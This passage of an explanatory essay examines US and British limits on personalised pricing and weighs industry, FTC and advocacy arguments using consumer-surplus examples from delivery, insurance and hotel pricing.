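Uber objects to the city bill because its food delivery service lets restaurants target discounts using searches and previous orders. Its spokesman said the law would put small restaurants at a disadvantage against national chains (Kim, 2026, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*). The council's speaker, Julie Menin, replied that it would not affect discounts. The state bill would let a delivery platform offer a one-time discount to a restaurant's new customers, or a discount based on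 earlier orders from that restaurant, but not one based on searches.

NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, also argues that the city's definition would catch everyday personalised discounts. The Partnership for New York City (2026), another business group, warns that companies facing different city and state rules would probably drop all pricing that uses customer data. All these groups speak for companies that sell through personalised offers or supply the tools for them. The attorney general's office also stands to gain, since the fines would fund its own consumer protection work.

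The surplus results support part of the industry's case. People who now get a discount would often pay more without it, and in markets like example B they might stop buying. The Partnership also predicts less price competition, which fits the models in which a seller that must charge everyone the same price matches fewer of its rivals' offers.

But a ban that ends discounts can also lead sellers to cut their list prices. In example A, students lose their $2 discount under a complete ban, but the seller cuts the list price by $1, and consumers as a whole gain. The number of discounts lost is therefore a poor measure of harm. In the food delivery study, too, estimated consumer surplus was highest when everyone got the same discount.

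### What have limits done so far?

The US laws are too new to provide much evidence of their effects. Of the state laws, only New York's disclosure act and Maryland's ban are in force, and Maryland's took effect just two months ago. It is also unclear how much personalised pricing there was to ban. Smalley notes that public evidence of it is limited, although many people suspect grocers, airlines and ride-hailing companies of doing it. In October, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

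Maryland's ban could provide good evidence because it has sharp boundaries. Researchers could compare shops just above and just below 15,000 square feet, or untaxed food and taxed goods in the same shop, before and after October 2026. They would need the prices customers paid after discounts. Large shops could obey the law by cancelling discounts to narrow their price differences, and the average price might then rise.

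Britain has limited price differences for longer. Since 2022, its financial regulator has banned insurers from charging renewing home and motor customers more than new ones. Renewals may still cost less, so the rule caps the price gap at zero in one direction only. The two groups differ in how likely they are to shop around, much like the captive and contested customers in the models of competition.

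An example shows why such a rule may do little for customers as a whole. Suppose a policy costs an insurer £300 a year to provide, and 100 people each buy cover for two years. Half of them switch insurer after the first year and pay the new-customer price in both years. The other half stay and pay £390 in the second year. If competition leaves insurers with no profit, the new-customer price is £270, so that the £90 profit on each of the 50 renewals offsets the £30 loss on each of the 150 new policies.

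With the rule, everyone pays £300 a year. People who stay save £60 over two years, people who switch pay £60 more, and total consumer surplus does not change. Customers as a whole would gain if the rule reduced insurers' profits or saved people the time they spend switching. They would lose if less shopping around weakened competition. At a single price of £310, for example, they would pay £2,000 more in total.

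A smaller gap between prices for new and renewing customers therefore shows only that insurers obey the rule. To find out whether customers gained, an evaluation has to compare average premiums with the cost of claims, with separate results for people who stay and people who switch. A legislature might well want the rule even if customers paid the same in total, because some people who stay with one insurer find it hard to compare offers.

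### Which arguments can consumer surplus settle?

Supporters of the New York bills present them mainly as a way to lower the cost of living. Kim reports that before the city council's vote, Menin told a press conference that personalised pricing "worsens the affordability crisis". Smalley quotes Mayor Zohran Mamdani as saying that when companies use your data to set your price, "you only stand to lose". Both claims are about prices, so we can check them against findings on consumer surplus. The mayor's claim is too strong, because most customers in the ZipRecruiter and Liftago studies stood to pay less under personalised pricing than under a uniform price, even though consumers as a whole stood to lose.

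The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, similarly claims that companies can now charge each customer the most that person is willing to pay (EPIC, 2026). That would be perfect price discrimination, but ZipRecruiter's model fell far short of it. In its draft, the FTC also expects real systems to be imperfect and to face competition in most cases.

The FTC reads the research as showing that some consumers gain while others lose, and that consumers become less likely to benefit as pricing becomes more sophisticated. The first claim fits the evidence well. The second is plausible for a monopolist with very accurate data, but it does not hold for every increase in sophistication. Using some additional customer characteristics to set prices at ZipRecruiter would have raised consumer surplus, and when two sellers compete, consumers can do better if both have data than if only one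 does.

#### Deception

The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices but has no power to ban personalised pricing outright. Its case depends on what customers believe. When the FTC released the draft, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said people assume that a listed price is the same for everybody. A customer who believes this has less reason to look elsewhere.

Consumer surplus can measure part of this harm. A customer who would pay $10 for a product and pays $8 gets a surplus of $2. With honest information, the customer could have bought it for $6 at another shop and gained $4. The rest of the objection applies even when the buyer loses nothing. The FTC cites a 1965 Supreme Court decision that bars sellers from falsely presenting an ordinary price as a special reduction, even if the buyer gets full value for the money.

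A practice is legally unfair only if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Findings on how personalised prices affect surplus would matter a great deal to that last test. The FTC largely avoids that comparison by arguing that sellers could produce any such benefits without hiding what they do. It takes no position on whether fully disclosed personalised prices can be unfair.

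#### Taking advantage of need

Many of the FTC's examples involve people in difficulty. A hotel charges a guest more because it infers from its data that they are travelling to a funeral. A ride costs more because the passenger seems to have a medical emergency, and a security camera costs more because the buyer was recently a victim of crime. The New York City Council cited a whistleblower's claim that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low.

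If the funeral guest would pay $300 for a room and the hotel charges $250 instead of $150, consumer surplus falls by $100 and the hotel gains $100, so total welfare does not change. The same is true of a rich tourist who would pay $300 for the view. Most people would see a difference between the two cases, but it is impossible to tell from willingness to pay alone whether it comes from wealth or need.

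The weighted averages that Dubé and Misra used would make this worse, because they give more weight to customers who gain little from buying. Someone in an emergency is willing to pay a great deal for a ride, and so still gains a lot from it at a high price. Their loss would therefore count for less than other people's. A legislature that wants to protect people in need has to target those situations directly, for example by forbidding the use of health data.

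#### Bargaining power

George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Smalley that shoppers have always had the advantage of being anonymous when a seller sets its price. Personalised pricing takes that advantage away, since the seller learns a lot about what the customer would pay while the customer learns almost nothing about the lowest price the seller would accept. The philosopher Jeffrey Moriarty has argued on similar grounds that a retailer that personalises prices competes unfairly for the surplus that a sale creates.

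In some competitive markets, better-informed sellers end up with less surplus. This weakens the argument if it is about money, but not if it is about whether the two sides deal with each other on fair terms, because a lower price does not make the terms fair. Many Dutch adults in the 2016 survey seem to have shared this concern about fairness, since most objected even to personalised discounts.

#### Privacy

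EPIC (2026) told New York's city council that privacy is a fundamental human right and that using people's personal information to set prices exploits them. On this view, the harm begins when a company collects the data, so a customer who gets a bargain has still been harmed. Surplus figures usually leave out this harm. Economists could add what people would pay to keep their data private, but that would treat privacy as something to buy and sell, which EPIC rejects.

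The privacy argument also fits the new laws only partly. A shop that may no longer use browsing history to set prices can still collect it for advertising. The exemption for loyalty schemes also encourages shops to enrol as many customers as possible, and customers to join. Smalley cites a Consumer Reports investigation that found the grocery chain Kroger tracks shoppers' purchases and behaviour and sells the data for targeted advertising. Kroger denies using personal data to set prices, so a ban on personalised pricing might leave its data collection unchanged. New Jersey's law goes somewhat further. A shop that uses personal data for a permitted discount needs the customer's consent to use the same data for anything else.
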